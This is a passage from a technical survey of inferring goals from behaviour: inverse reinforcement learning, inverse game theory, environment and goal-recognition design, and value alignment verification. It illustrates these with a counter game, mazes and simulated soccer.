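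This ambiguity, unlike the one in the counter game, remains however many environments the observer tries. If a planner and a reward function explain the player's moves in every environment, so do the reversed planner and the reversed reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer who acts on a reward function inferred this way can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the greatest possible loss.

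The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program also yields the policy with a few extra lines, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But some absurd explanations are about that short:

- The player wants nothing, and its planner produces these moves whatever the reward function.
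- The player gets a point for each move that it in fact makes, and its planner takes the largest immediate reward.
- The player loses a point for each such move, and its planner takes the smallest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being would be considerably longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate and wine. As evidence, they cite the variation in people's judgements about what is rational and the long failure to find a simple theory.

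The conjecture is open to doubt. A sensible account of a person's behaviour may be long and still be the shortest way to generate it. The absurd explanations have to generate the same behaviour, so they would then contain the sensible one and be slightly longer. A similar argument would count against physics, where one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. One answer is that physicists mainly need to predict events, whereas someone dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward function also has to identify which behaviour is a mistake, and correct predictions do not test that.

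The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. "Wants to win and picks the best move" is about as long as "wants to lose and picks the worst move", and which is shorter may depend on the programming language. To choose between them, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, a belief about goals or rationality that does not come from the observations. The assumption that a game program is good at pursuing its goal is easy to defend if its programmers kept the versions that won. The observer could ask a person what their goal is, but would then have to assume that the answer is sincere.

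A weaker assumption is that players learn from experience. If a beginner at chess wins more often with practice, the observer can infer that the beginner wants to win. The observer doesn't have to assume that any particular move was good. This wouldn't work in the counter game, where practice can't change who wins.

### Inferring how long a player thought

Some methods assume that the player searches for good moves but may stop too early. This is more flexible than assuming softmax errors, though much more restrictive than allowing the player to plan in any way. In a softmax model, the chance of a mistake depends only on how much worse it is than the best move. A search model also allows for a player missing a valuable move because it is hard to find.

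Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both the player's rewards and its *budget*, the number of steps it searches before choosing. They look for the rewards and mix of budgets that make the observed moves most probable. To do this efficiently, they use search algorithms that can stop at any point and still recommend a move, so a single long search also gives the recommendation for every smaller budget.

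In the counter game, a plain winner that looks only one move ahead will take 3 from a pile of 3 because it sees the win. At a pile of 7, neither move ends the game, so it has no reason to prefer either. The quick winner from the first worked example takes 3 from both piles. Play at a pile of 3 would therefore not show whether an agent searches only one move ahead or wants a quick win, but play at 7 could.

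Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each with a different reward. The agents looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead. The method predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. It also recovered their search depths almost perfectly, whereas the softmax model showed no significant differences between the agents. Conditions were ideal because the agents searched in the way the method assumed. Even so, Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, so the method was better at inferring how far the agents looked ahead than what they wanted.

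The chess experiment used a network trained on about 6 million human moves, then used about 75,000 more moves to infer how many positions different groups of players searched (their "budgets"). With players grouped by rating, the method predicted 44.17% of moves. A rival model, which varied how much the search relied on the network's initial estimates instead of how long the search ran, predicted 43.77%. The network without search predicted 42.06%.

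The gain in accuracy is small, but the budgets are plausible, since they were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time. However, the chess model assumed that everyone wanted to win instead of inferring the players' goals, so it could only account for the moves of someone playing for a draw by a different amount of thought.

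## What changes when the player faces an opponent?

When an opponent doesn't follow a fixed rule that the player knows, the observer has to infer both the player's objective and the replies the player expected, because the observer can't simply treat the opponent as part of the environment.

Suppose a player in the counter game wants as many counters as possible and takes 1 from a pile of 7. If it expects the opponent always to take 1, this is a mistake, because taking 3 would bring it six counters by the end of the game instead of five. If it expects the opponent to take 3 whenever possible, both moves lead to four counters. So an observer who sees the player take 1 can rule out this objective only if they know the player expected the opponent always to take 1.

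The other player's choices also determine what the observer sees. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) illustrates this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In one version, each gets 3 if both choose stag, 1 if both choose hare and 0 if they choose differently. If both always choose stag, they are in a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither could do better by changing only its own choice.

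An observer who sees only the equilibrium in which both hunters choose stag learns that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The observations don't limit what the hunters would get if both chose hare, or what a hunter would get for choosing stag alone. They therefore fit both a game in which the first hunter prefers stag whatever the other does and a game with other equilibria in which the hunters make different choices.

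### When a player's frequencies depend on the other's payoffs

In many games, the players move at the same time and can exploit a predictable opponent, so each has a reason to choose at random. In the game below, each cell gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | a, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

The row player wants to end up at top left or bottom right, and the column player wants to avoid both. Let p be the probability that the row player chooses top, and q the probability that the column player chooses left.

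On average, top earns the row player aq and bottom earns it 1 − q. Unless these payoffs are equal, the row player does better by always choosing the higher one, so in equilibrium q = 1/(1 + a). The column player loses p on average by choosing left and 1 − p by choosing right, so p = 1/2 by the same reasoning.

When a is 1, both players choose each of their moves half the time. Raising a to 3 triples the row player's prize at top left, but the row player still chooses top half the time, because if it chose top more often, the column player would always choose right. Instead, the column player chooses left less often, going from half the time to a quarter.

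An observer who watches only the row player therefore learns nothing about a. If both players are in equilibrium, the column player's choices reveal it, since a = (1 − q)/q. The row player's moves are equally good for it, and in equilibrium it plays them at the frequencies that leave the column player with no better reply. Its own payoffs don't determine those frequencies.

The row player's payoffs do affect its own frequencies if both players are softmax agents. They are in a *quantal response equilibrium* when each responds to how the other actually plays. With a = 3 and a temperature of 1, the row player chooses top about 66% of the time and the column player chooses left about 42% of the time. The observer can infer from the row player's frequencies that top is worth about 0.67 more to it than bottom. This difference must equal 0.42a − 0.58, so a is about 3.

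### Which payoffs fit an observed equilibrium?

Researchers call the general problem of inferring payoffs from play *inverse game theory*. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies the *feasible payoff set*, which contains every pair of payoff tables that would make the observed play an equilibrium. This set is the two-player equivalent of the consistent reward set for a single agent.

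A player's payoffs belong to the set if all the moves the player sometimes makes have the same average payoff against the opponent's play, and no move it never makes has a higher one. The first condition gives equations, but the second gives only inequalities. If the observer of the two-by-two game didn't know any of the row player's four payoffs, the column player's frequencies would give only one equation for them.

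This makes it important to know whether a player makes a move very rarely or never. Suppose the opponent always chooses the same column, and a player with two moves has so far made only the second. The first move could be much worse if the player never makes it, but must be exactly as good if the player makes it even once in a million rounds. Barbara and colleagues prove that no fixed number of observations can distinguish these cases if moves can be arbitrarily rare.

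The problem is manageable if the observer knows that the player makes each move in its repertoire at least, say, 1% of the time. The observer then has a 95% chance of seeing any particular one of those moves within about 300 rounds. Barbara and colleagues show that a simple procedure needs close to the fewest possible observations. The procedure records how often each player makes each move and returns all the payoffs for which those frequencies would be an equilibrium.

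Another solution is to assume that the players are only close to equilibrium, so that each may fall short of its best possible payoff by up to α. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and α is 0.2, we can infer almost the same thing about a player's payoffs whether it makes the first move 5% of the time or never. The first move can be better than the second by at most 0.21 if the player makes it 5% of the time, and by at most 0.20 if the player never makes it. In both cases, it can be worse by any amount within the payoff range. But halving α roughly doubles the number of observations the method needs.

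### Counting equations for softmax players

Softmax players make every move with nonzero probability, so every move provides an equation. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts these equations for *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table of payoffs describes both players' objectives.

Suppose the row player has m moves and the column player has n. If the row player makes move i with probability pᵢ and the temperature is λ, then

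λ · ln(pᵢ/p₁) = (average payoff of move i) − (average payoff of move 1).

The averages depend on how often the column player makes each move, which the observer can see. This gives m − 1 equations, one for each of the row player's moves except move 1. The column player's choices give another n − 1, for a total of m + n − 2.

The table has mn payoffs, so the number of unknowns grows faster than the number of equations as moves are added. A game with three moves on each side has 4 equations for 9 unknown payoffs. One of the five remaining degrees of freedom is harmless, since adding the same amount to every payoff never changes how anyone plays. The other four can matter if one of the players starts to play differently. With ten moves on each side, there are 18 equations for 100 payoffs.

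Liao and colleagues assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, so the observer needs to find only the d weights. In a battle over territory, for example, the features might be the land gained and the soldiers lost. Each equation compares a move with move 1, using the average change in each feature if the player switched between them. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are identifiable if and only if the matrix of these changes has rank d, meaning that d of the equations are independent.

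This requires d to be no larger than m + n − 2, so a three-by-three game can reveal at most four weights. But having enough equations doesn't guarantee that the weights can be recovered. Suppose two softmax players play rock-paper-scissors for an unknown stake. There are four equations and only one unknown, but each player chooses each move a third of the time whatever the stake is, even if it is zero or both players want to lose. Every move has the same average result against such an opponent, so the matrix contains only zeros and its rank is 0 instead of the required 1.

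When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues' method returns a range of weights that fit the observations instead of a single estimate. The error in the estimated payoffs shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds observed if the condition holds. Both results depend on the observer having chosen the right features.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider a different restriction, in which each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the row player's move and another that depends on the column player's. In a zero-sum game with softmax players, the observer can then recover the parts up to a constant. In a single-round game, however, this assumption means that each player has one move that is best whatever the other does, which rules out rock-paper-scissors.

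The equations above also assume that the observer knows the temperature. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, drop this assumption. As with a single softmax agent, play reveals the payoffs only relative to the temperature. Virk and colleagues show that the observer can recover both the weights and the temperature if three conditions hold:

- The observer knows the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares).
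- The matrix of feature differences has rank d.
- At least one player makes some moves more often than others.

The first condition supplies information that the moves don't contain. If the true size is 5 and the true temperature is 2, an observer who assumes a size of 1 will estimate a temperature of 0.4 and weights that are all five times too small. The weights will still be in the right proportions, and in Virk and colleagues' simulations the proportions stayed accurate even when the assumed size was wrong by a factor of ten. The observer can learn how much the players care about one feature relative to another, but not how carefully they play.

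### A simulated game of soccer

Most games last more than one round, so a player's moves also affect which positions come next. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) tried to recover rewards from a simplified game of soccer in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*. Players A and B move at the same time on a grid of 20 squares. Each can stay or step to a neighbouring square, and whoever has the ball can also shoot from anywhere. If they land on the same square, the ball may change hands. A player scores by carrying or shooting the ball into either of two goal squares, and the chance that a shot succeeds depends on where the shooter stands.

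The observer knew both players' complete policies, how the players and the ball move, and that the game was zero-sum. It had to infer where the goals were and how likely a shot from each square was to succeed. The method starts with a guess about the rewards, then uses that guess to look for the most plausible reward function under which each player's policy is optimal against the other's.

Lin and colleagues tried three guesses. The first rewarded a player for having the ball. The second rewarded shots and carrying the ball to any square at the correct end of the grid. The third rewarded shots and carrying the ball to only the two real goal squares. They also ran each version with and without information about which rewards should be equal, such as that the value of a shot depends only on the shooter's position.

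The inferred rewards were tested in games where a new player, C, used them to play against B, who knew the true rewards. In these games, the ball had a 40% chance of changing hands in a collision, down from 60%, so that C could not simply copy A. The table shows the average error in the inferred chances of a successful shot and how many of the games with a winner C won.

| Guess about the rewards | Knows which rewards are equal? | Error | C's wins |
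|---|---|---|---|
| Having the ball | No | 0.45 | 0% |
| Having the ball | Yes | 0.07 | 49.6% |
| Correct end of the grid | No | 0.22 | 37.6% |
| Correct end of the grid | Yes | 0.04 | 49.7% |
| Correct goal squares | No | 0.21 | 37.6% |
| Correct goal squares | Yes | 0.03 | 49.2% |

All six reward functions are consistent with the policies the observer saw, but they led to very different results. C won 49.95% of the games with the true rewards and 22.8% when it chose moves at random. With the worst of the inferred reward functions, C did much worse than it did with random moves, possibly because that function still rewarded C for keeping the ball, which doesn't require scoring. Knowing which rewards were equal helped much more than having a better guess about their values, probably because each observation then provided information about many positions.

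The method also learned less about shooting when the ball rarely changed hands. If the chance of losing the ball in a collision is 20%, a player can carry it to the goal with probability at least 0.41, so it never shoots from squares where a shot succeeds only 10% or 30% of the time. Its policy shows that shooting from there isn't worthwhile, but not how low the chance of success is. When players are more likely to lose the ball, they shoot from more places, which reveals more about the value of those shots.

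### Learning by changing one's own play

An observer who is also one of the players can vary its own moves to see how the other player responds. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that this is sometimes necessary. In the games it studies, a *leader* commits to a policy and a *follower* responds to it as a softmax agent. The leader knows its own payoffs but not the follower's.

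The proof uses two games that look the same to a leader who never changes its policy. Suppose the leader and the follower each choose left or right, and the leader decides by tossing a fair coin. A follower who wants to match the leader gets 3/4 of a point for making the same choice and 1/4 for making a different one. For a follower who wants to differ, these payoffs are reversed. Against a fair coin, left and right are tied for both followers, so each chooses left half the time, and the leader can't tell which follower it is facing, however much data it collects.

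Now suppose the leader earns a point whenever the follower chooses left. The leader should always choose left if the follower wants to match, and always choose right if the follower wants to differ. The table shows how often each follower chooses left when the temperature is 0.1.

| How often the leader chooses left | Follower who wants to match | Follower who wants to differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
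| 60% | 73% | 27% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Always choosing left therefore earns the leader 0.993 points per round on average if the follower wants to match, but only 0.007 if it wants to differ. Whatever the leader does, it will earn at least 0.49 points per round less than the best possible result against one of the two followers. But choosing left 60% of the time would soon show the leader which follower it was facing.

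Starting with a different fixed policy wouldn't have guaranteed success either. Bergerault and colleagues show that for any fixed policy, there can be two followers who respond to it identically but require opposite policies from the leader. The leader's policy acts as part of the follower's environment, so changing it is similar to observing a single agent in several environments.

Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of known features. It works as follows:

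1. Try a planned mixture of moves to get a rough estimate of the weights.
2. Find the weights that make all the follower's responses so far most probable.
3. Choose the policy whose response should reveal the most about the weights that are still uncertain.
4. Observe the follower's response, then repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Adopt the policy that would be best if the final estimate were correct.

They prove that after the initial stage, the leader's shortfall compared with its best possible policy shrinks as one over the square root of the number of interactions, apart from logarithmic factors. Reducing the shortfall to a tenth therefore takes about a hundred times as many interactions. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

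Choosing policies carefully is most useful when few of the leader's moves reveal anything about the follower. In one simulated game, only one of the leader's many moves affected the follower's reward. That move earned the leader a point if the follower gave the right response, which it did about 88% of the time. Every other move earned 0.75 points for certain and revealed nothing. The algorithm quickly learned what it needed about the follower. Choosing policies at random was slower, and the gap widened as the number of uninformative moves grew.

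Bergerault and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a simulation of anti-poaching patrols in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The simulation is based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers choose how often to use each of 23 patrol routes, and a poacher responds by choosing one of 23 locations. The poacher's true reward is the value of the location, reduced by up to two-thirds depending on how much of it the patrol covers. The algorithm had to learn the weights of three features: the value, the coverage and their product.

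They compared it with choosing patrol policies at random, either once or afresh each time, and with three methods that learn from fixed expert play. Those three had a head start because they learned from patrols that were already good. On average over 50 runs, the algorithm roughly matched or beat all the other methods after up to 1,600 poacher responses. Its advantage over the best of them was small for the rangers' original objective. It did better when the rangers used the inferred rewards to plan patrols for ten new objectives, such as protecting different parts of the park.

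This experiment is evidence that varying one's policy speeds up learning, but probably not that varying it was necessary to identify the three weights. Even a fixed patrol policy gives 22 equations for them, which should usually be enough with unlimited data.

The poachers were also simulated softmax agents that responded to each patrol policy without considering what the rangers would learn. A real poacher who noticed the changing patrols could avoid the most valuable locations for a while to mislead the rangers. The theory covers only single-round games and requires the leader to know the follower's temperature. The initial stage required by the proof also grows exponentially as the follower gets closer to perfect play, although leaving it out made little difference in the anti-poaching simulation.

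## How can environments be chosen so that rival goals lead to different moves?

An experimenter who controls the environment can learn more about what a player wants than another player can by varying its own moves, because the experimenter decides which moves are available and where each one leads. The aim is to build a *probe*, which is a position, rule change or other test in which rival objectives would lead to different choices.

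### When the experimenter can change everything

Suppose an experimenter can decide where every move leads and can see the agent's whole policy in each environment. Amin and Singh prove that a small number of environments then reveals the reward of every state as closely as the experimenter likes, apart from the harmless choice of units and zero point. Their method has two stages:

1. Sort the states into pairs. In each state, one move stays put and the other goes to the other state of the pair, so the agent's choice shows which of the two it likes at least as much. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state.
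2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads either to the best state or to the worst. If the agent gambles, the state is worth no more than the gamble, and the experimenter lowers the chance of reaching the best state. If the agent stays, the experimenter raises it. Each environment halves the range of possible values for all the states at once.

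With 100 states, finding the best state takes 7 environments and finding the worst takes another 7. Six rounds of gambles then place every other state to within 1% of the distance between worst and best, bringing the total to 20 environments. A million states would need 46. The number of environments grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

In the counter game, ordinary play without discounting never shows how much a player cares about winning. Suppose the experimenter can hand out results directly, and the player values a win at 1 and each counter at 0.25. Pairwise choices show that the player prefers winning with 1 counter to losing with 3, and losing with 3 to losing with none. The experimenter then offers the player a choice between losing with 3 counters for certain and a gamble between winning with 1 counter and losing with none.

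| Chance of winning with 1 counter | Player's choice | What this shows about the value of a counter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Keeps the 3 counters | At least 0.20 of a win |
| 75% | Gambles | At most 0.33 of a win |
| 62.5% | Gambles | At most 0.26 of a win |
| 56.25% | Keeps the 3 counters | At least 0.23 of a win |

Tied moves cause no problem here. If the chance of winning were exactly 60%, the player could choose either option, and the true value would still lie within the remaining range. The exception is an agent that wants nothing, for which the method could return any reward function.

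### Choosing from a limited set of environments

Few experimenters have this much control over the environment. A researcher studying a mouse in a maze can move the walls, but can't make one step carry the mouse from one corner to the opposite corner.

Amin and Singh propose a greedy method for an experimenter with a limited set of environments. The experimenter keeps track of the set of reward functions consistent with all the behaviour seen so far. For each available environment, the experimenter calculates how much this set would shrink if the agent showed its least informative possible policy there, then picks the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction, observes the agent in it and repeats the process.

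Amin and Singh prove that the greedy method is not much worse than the best possible strategy. It needs about 46 environments to come within 1% of the reduction that the best strategy can guarantee with 10. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an environment rules out fewer new reward functions when earlier environments have already ruled out many.

They tested the method on the same 100-square mazes as before, with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. The experimenter could only add or remove walls. The table shows the average error on the worst square.

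| How the experimenter chose the mazes | Number of mazes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best single maze | 1 | More than 5 |
| Better of two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy method | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy method | 25 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.97 is too large to tell a reward of 1 from no reward, while an error of 0.27 is small enough. By the end, additional random mazes barely helped, possibly because the agent had already shown all the behavior that typical random mazes can elicit. The greedy method was still improving, even though it considered only 10 sampled mazes in each round and estimated the size of the consistent reward set from 1,000 sampled reward functions.

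### Adding known rewards to unknown ones

Changing a task's reward is sometimes easier than changing how the environment works. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a program that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Each task has a known reward, such as one for parking a car. The person also has an unknown reward that stays the same in every task, such as one for not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The best behaviour maximises the sum of the two rewards.

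If the program can choose the tasks, it can give the person two moves in each state: staying there or going to a reference state worth zero. It can also set a known reward for each state, which is added to the person's unknown reward. If the person stays, the two rewards add up to at least zero. By adjusting the known rewards after each demonstration, the program can run a binary search for every state's unknown reward at once. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations determine each of them to within 0.001, however many states there are. The known rewards provide the scale for measuring the unknown ones. Amin and Singh's gambles use the best and worst states as the scale, and finding those states takes more environments as the number of states grows.

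Adding known rewards is less useful if the environment is fixed. In the counter game against an opponent who always takes 1, the player prefers taking 3 whenever b + c is positive, where *b* is its penalty per move and *c* its reward per counter. An experimenter could subtract a known amount from the player's reward for each counter it takes and raise that amount until the player switches to taking 1. The amount at that point equals b + c. But the value of winning would remain unknown, because the player's moves don't affect whether it wins. Amin and colleagues point out that, in general, no change to the known rewards can reveal a part of the reward that adds up to the same total under every policy.

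Usually the program has no say in which tasks come up. Amin and colleagues therefore also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The program proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. The program keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, containing the reward functions that are still possible, and acts on the one at the centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the program draws a smaller ellipsoid around what is left. With d unknown rewards, it makes at most

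2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For 10 unknown rewards and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any program to make a number of mistakes proportional to d · ln(1/ε).

Even with a limit on its mistakes, the program may never find out what the person wants. If the same task comes up every day, the program makes at most one mistake, copies the demonstration from then on and learns nothing more.

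### Looking for environments where a wrong guess is costly

The greedy method tries to rule out as many reward functions as possible, including some whose differences would never affect what anyone should do. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, concentrate on the differences that matter. Their program starts with a probability for each reward function and updates it after each demonstration. It chooses the next environment as follows:

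1. For each available environment, find the policy with the smallest expected loss given the current probabilities. The loss is how far the policy falls short of the best one for the true reward function.
2. Choose the environment in which this smallest expected loss is largest.

The rule also avoids mazes with no route to a goal. All policies are about equally bad in such a maze, so the expected loss is close to zero.

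Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrate the method with a maze containing three goal squares and strips of lava. The expert walks to the nearest goal and avoids the lava. The program can move obstacles but not the goals or the lava. If the maze never changes, the expert visits the same goal every time, so more demonstrations will never reveal the other two. Three mazes chosen by the program, with two demonstrations in each, were enough to find all three goals and most of the lava. Three random mazes weren't enough, and some random mazes had no route to any goal.

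They then tried an approximate version on harder problems: a maze with continuous movement and three simulated robots that hop, run or swim. The program learned a reward function from 50 demonstrations. They tested a new policy, trained on that reward function, in environments the program had not seen, with different walls, or different gravity and robot bodies. In the table, 100 is the expert's performance and 0 is a random policy's.

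| Task | Program chose the environments | Random choice of environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopping robot | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| Running robot | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimming robot | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Learning from several environments helped a good deal with the hopping and running robots, but choosing those environments carefully added nothing. Careful choice did help in the maze and with the swimming robot. A program that just copied the expert's moves scored 130 with the swimming robot, better than any of the learned reward functions, but no more than 22 on the other tasks. So a policy can sometimes work in new environments even if the goal behind it is unknown.

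### Making the goal show early

Researchers in automated planning study a related problem, in which an observer has a short list of possible goals and wants to know as soon as possible which one an agent is pursuing. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, measure how bad an environment is for this purpose by its *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an agent can take along a shortest route to one goal while still being on a shortest route to another.

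Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international flights. Each gate is six steps from the entrance. A passenger can walk straight ahead for four steps before having to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

The problem arises because several routes are equally short. On an open grid, there are 15 shortest routes to a point four steps ahead and two to the side. A passenger who turns at once reveals the gate on the first step, while one who walks straight ahead before turning doesn't reveal it until the fifth. Since an observer can't rely on passengers to choose a route that reveals the gate early, the measure uses the route that reveals it latest.

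A single barrier just in front of the entrance reduces the measure to 0. It makes every passenger turn left or right on the first step, without making either gate farther away. The barrier removes a move that was equally good for both goals and leaves only moves that are better for one goal than the other. Keren and colleagues look for changes like this, which reduce the measure as much as possible without lengthening the shortest route to any goal. Among these, they prefer the one that blocks the fewest moves.

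Listing every shortest route would take too long in a large environment. A planner can instead find routes for two imaginary agents with different goals, giving them a small discount for each step they take together. The discount is too small to make a detour worthwhile, so both agents still take shortest routes, but they stay together for as long as they can. The number of steps they share is the worst-case distinctiveness for those two goals.

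Sometimes an agent's moves don't reveal its goal before it gets there. Ang, Chan and colleagues give an example in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, where one goal is two squares up and two to the right, and another is two squares beyond it. Any shortest route to the nearer goal is also the start of a shortest route to the farther one, so the agent can take all four steps to the nearer goal without revealing which it wants. Blocking three moves reduces the number of steps it can take without revealing its goal to two. A player in the counter game who takes 3 from every odd pile keeps its goal hidden in the same way.

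### When the agent wanders or hides its goal

These designs can fail if the agent doesn't take a shortest route. In Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, passengers in the same airport may take up to two extra steps. The worst-case distinctiveness rises to 6 and the single barrier no longer helps, although three barriers bring it down to 0. A passenger might use the extra steps to wander harmlessly or to set off towards the wrong gate on purpose.

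An agent with a strong reason to hide its goal may accept a much longer detour. Ang and colleagues argue that worst-case distinctiveness is then the wrong measure, because it is based on how an agent would move if nobody were watching. They treat the problem as a game between an attacker heading for one of several targets and a defender who doesn't know which. At each step, the attacker moves and the defender chooses a target to guard. Whenever the defender guards the right one, it gains points and the attacker loses the same number. The attacker must therefore weigh a short route against one that leaves the defender unsure of the target.

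Before the game starts, the defender can put a penalty on a few of the attacker's moves. In one example with two equally likely targets, the defender could expect 30 points without penalties and 43.3 with the best choice of three moves to penalise. A faster method that chose the penalised moves one at a time reached 40. Some of this gain may not come from recognising the target sooner, because the defender also receives the points that the attacker loses in penalties.

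People don't always take the shortest route, even when they have nothing to hide. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) had 200 people steer through small grids to a given goal. A model that assumed shortest routes predicted 71% of held-out participants' moves, while a neural network trained on the other participants' moves predicted 84%. Kasumba and colleagues conclude that people are far from optimal. But part of the gap may come from how people break ties, because a model that predicts only one of several equally short routes will miss some optimal moves.

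In a second experiment, the researchers redesigned 30 grids using the trained network as their model of human behaviour, and recruited another 200 people. People with different goals shared fewer moves in these grids than in the original ones or in grids designed for agents that take shortest routes. Their goals were also easier to infer from the first part of their route. An inaccurate model of the player's habits can therefore weaken a probe, even if the player isn't trying to deceive anyone.

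### Checking a goal instead of finding it

Sometimes an observer only needs to know whether an agent's goal matches a given one. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) presents tests for this in the case of a robot that is supposed to do what a person wants. The robot is aligned in an environment if its behaviour is optimal under the person's reward function. Brown and colleagues mostly assume that the robot is rational, meaning it makes only moves that are optimal under its own reward function. They also assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features.

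A robot whose reward function belongs to the consistent reward set for the person's policy may still behave correctly only by luck, because on a face of this set, some other move is just as good for the robot as the person's move. Suppose a person wants counters, the opponent always takes 1, and the person always takes 3. The reward function of a robot that only wants to win is on the face where b + c = 0. This robot may take 3 every time because of the order in which its program lists the moves, and start taking 1 when a programmer changes that order.

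Brown and colleagues therefore use a stricter condition. Every move that is optimal for the person must be strictly better for the robot than every move that isn't. If *w* is the list of the robot's weights, and Φ(s, a) lists the expected discounted total of each feature after move *a* in state *s*, the condition is

w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every state *s*, every optimal move *a* and every other move *b*. The totals assume that the person's policy chooses all the later moves. A rational robot that meets the condition is certain to be aligned. A robot that fails may still be aligned, for example if it strongly dislikes one of two moves that the person considers equally good and always makes the other.

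Many of these inequalities are usually redundant. In the counter game with piles of up to 8, they all reduce to b + c > 0, so one question about b + c is enough to test the robot. In larger problems, linear programming can remove every inequality that the others imply. In one grid with a goal, dry land and water, only two questions remained: whether the robot would rather reach the goal than keep walking on land, and whether it preferred land to water.

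The tester could check what the robot values by reading its reward weights, asking for the rewards or values it assigns to particular states, or asking which of two routes it prefers. If the question is about routes, the robot must be able to answer "neither", or it could again pass by luck when the routes are tied.

Watching the robot's moves can't provide the same certainty. Suppose a robot chooses at random and makes an acceptable move 99% of the time in some state. It has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks there, and no finite number of checks reduces the chance to zero. A tester who could read the exact probability of each move would avoid this problem.

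Tests based on moves can still be useful. In simulations on random grids, checking the robot's moves along a few informative routes was almost always accurate. Checking only the states behind the non-redundant inequalities took fewer questions but let more misaligned robots pass.

Brown and colleagues also tested a driving simulation in which the person's reward function was unknown, so they built the test from the person's preferences between routes. With simulated preferences, one six-question test classified every reward function correctly. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

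### When two environments are enough

A robot that passes a test in one environment might still fail in another. Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester can design environments freely and see the robot's whole policy, testing it in two environments is enough to check it for every environment with the same states.

The proof uses the same gambles as Amin and Singh's method. The tester already knows how much the person values each state, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In every state between these, the robot can stay or take a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. In one environment, the chance of reaching the best state is slightly below the value of the current state, so the robot should always stay, while in the other it is slightly above, so the robot should always gamble. A robot that does both must value every state almost exactly as the person does.

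To keep the robot's loss to at most ε, the chances of winning should differ from the person's values by ε(1 − γ)/2, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the difference is 0.005. Suppose, as in the first table, that a person values losing with 3 counters at 60% of the way from the worst result to the best. A robot with the same preferences should keep the 3 counters when the chance of winning is 59.5% and gamble when it is 60.5%.

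Finding an unknown reward function takes more environments when there are more states or the required accuracy is higher. Checking whether a robot has a known reward function always takes two environments, because the tester can test the gambles that matter directly. But if the robot fails, the test doesn't show what its goal is, and that goal might still be close enough to the known one to cause no harm. A robot with no goal could also pass by luck.

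### When the assumptions fail

Binary search relies on every answer being right. If the player who values a counter at 0.25 of a win mistakenly takes the 50% gamble on the first question, the search then considers only lower chances, and the estimate can't rise above 0.20 however many questions follow. Repeating each question protects against occasional mistakes, which are most likely when the options are almost equally good and a wrong answer does little damage.

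Repetition doesn't help if the player makes the same mistake every time. A player that overrates small chances of winning will seem to value counters less than it really does. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed player, which always picks the worst move for its goal, would mislead the experimenter in every environment.

The guarantees also require a list of features that covers everything the player might care about. Suppose a robot passes the counter-game test because b + c is 1, but it also gets a bonus of 2 whenever it faces a pile of 5. It will take 1 from a pile of 7 to reach that pile, which is a mistake for a person who wants counters. If the tester leaves the bonus out of the features, questions about wins, counters and moves won't uncover it. Amin and Singh's method doesn't need a list of features, but it assumes that rewards depend only on the state, so it can detect a wish for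 counters only if the description of each state includes how many counters the player has taken.

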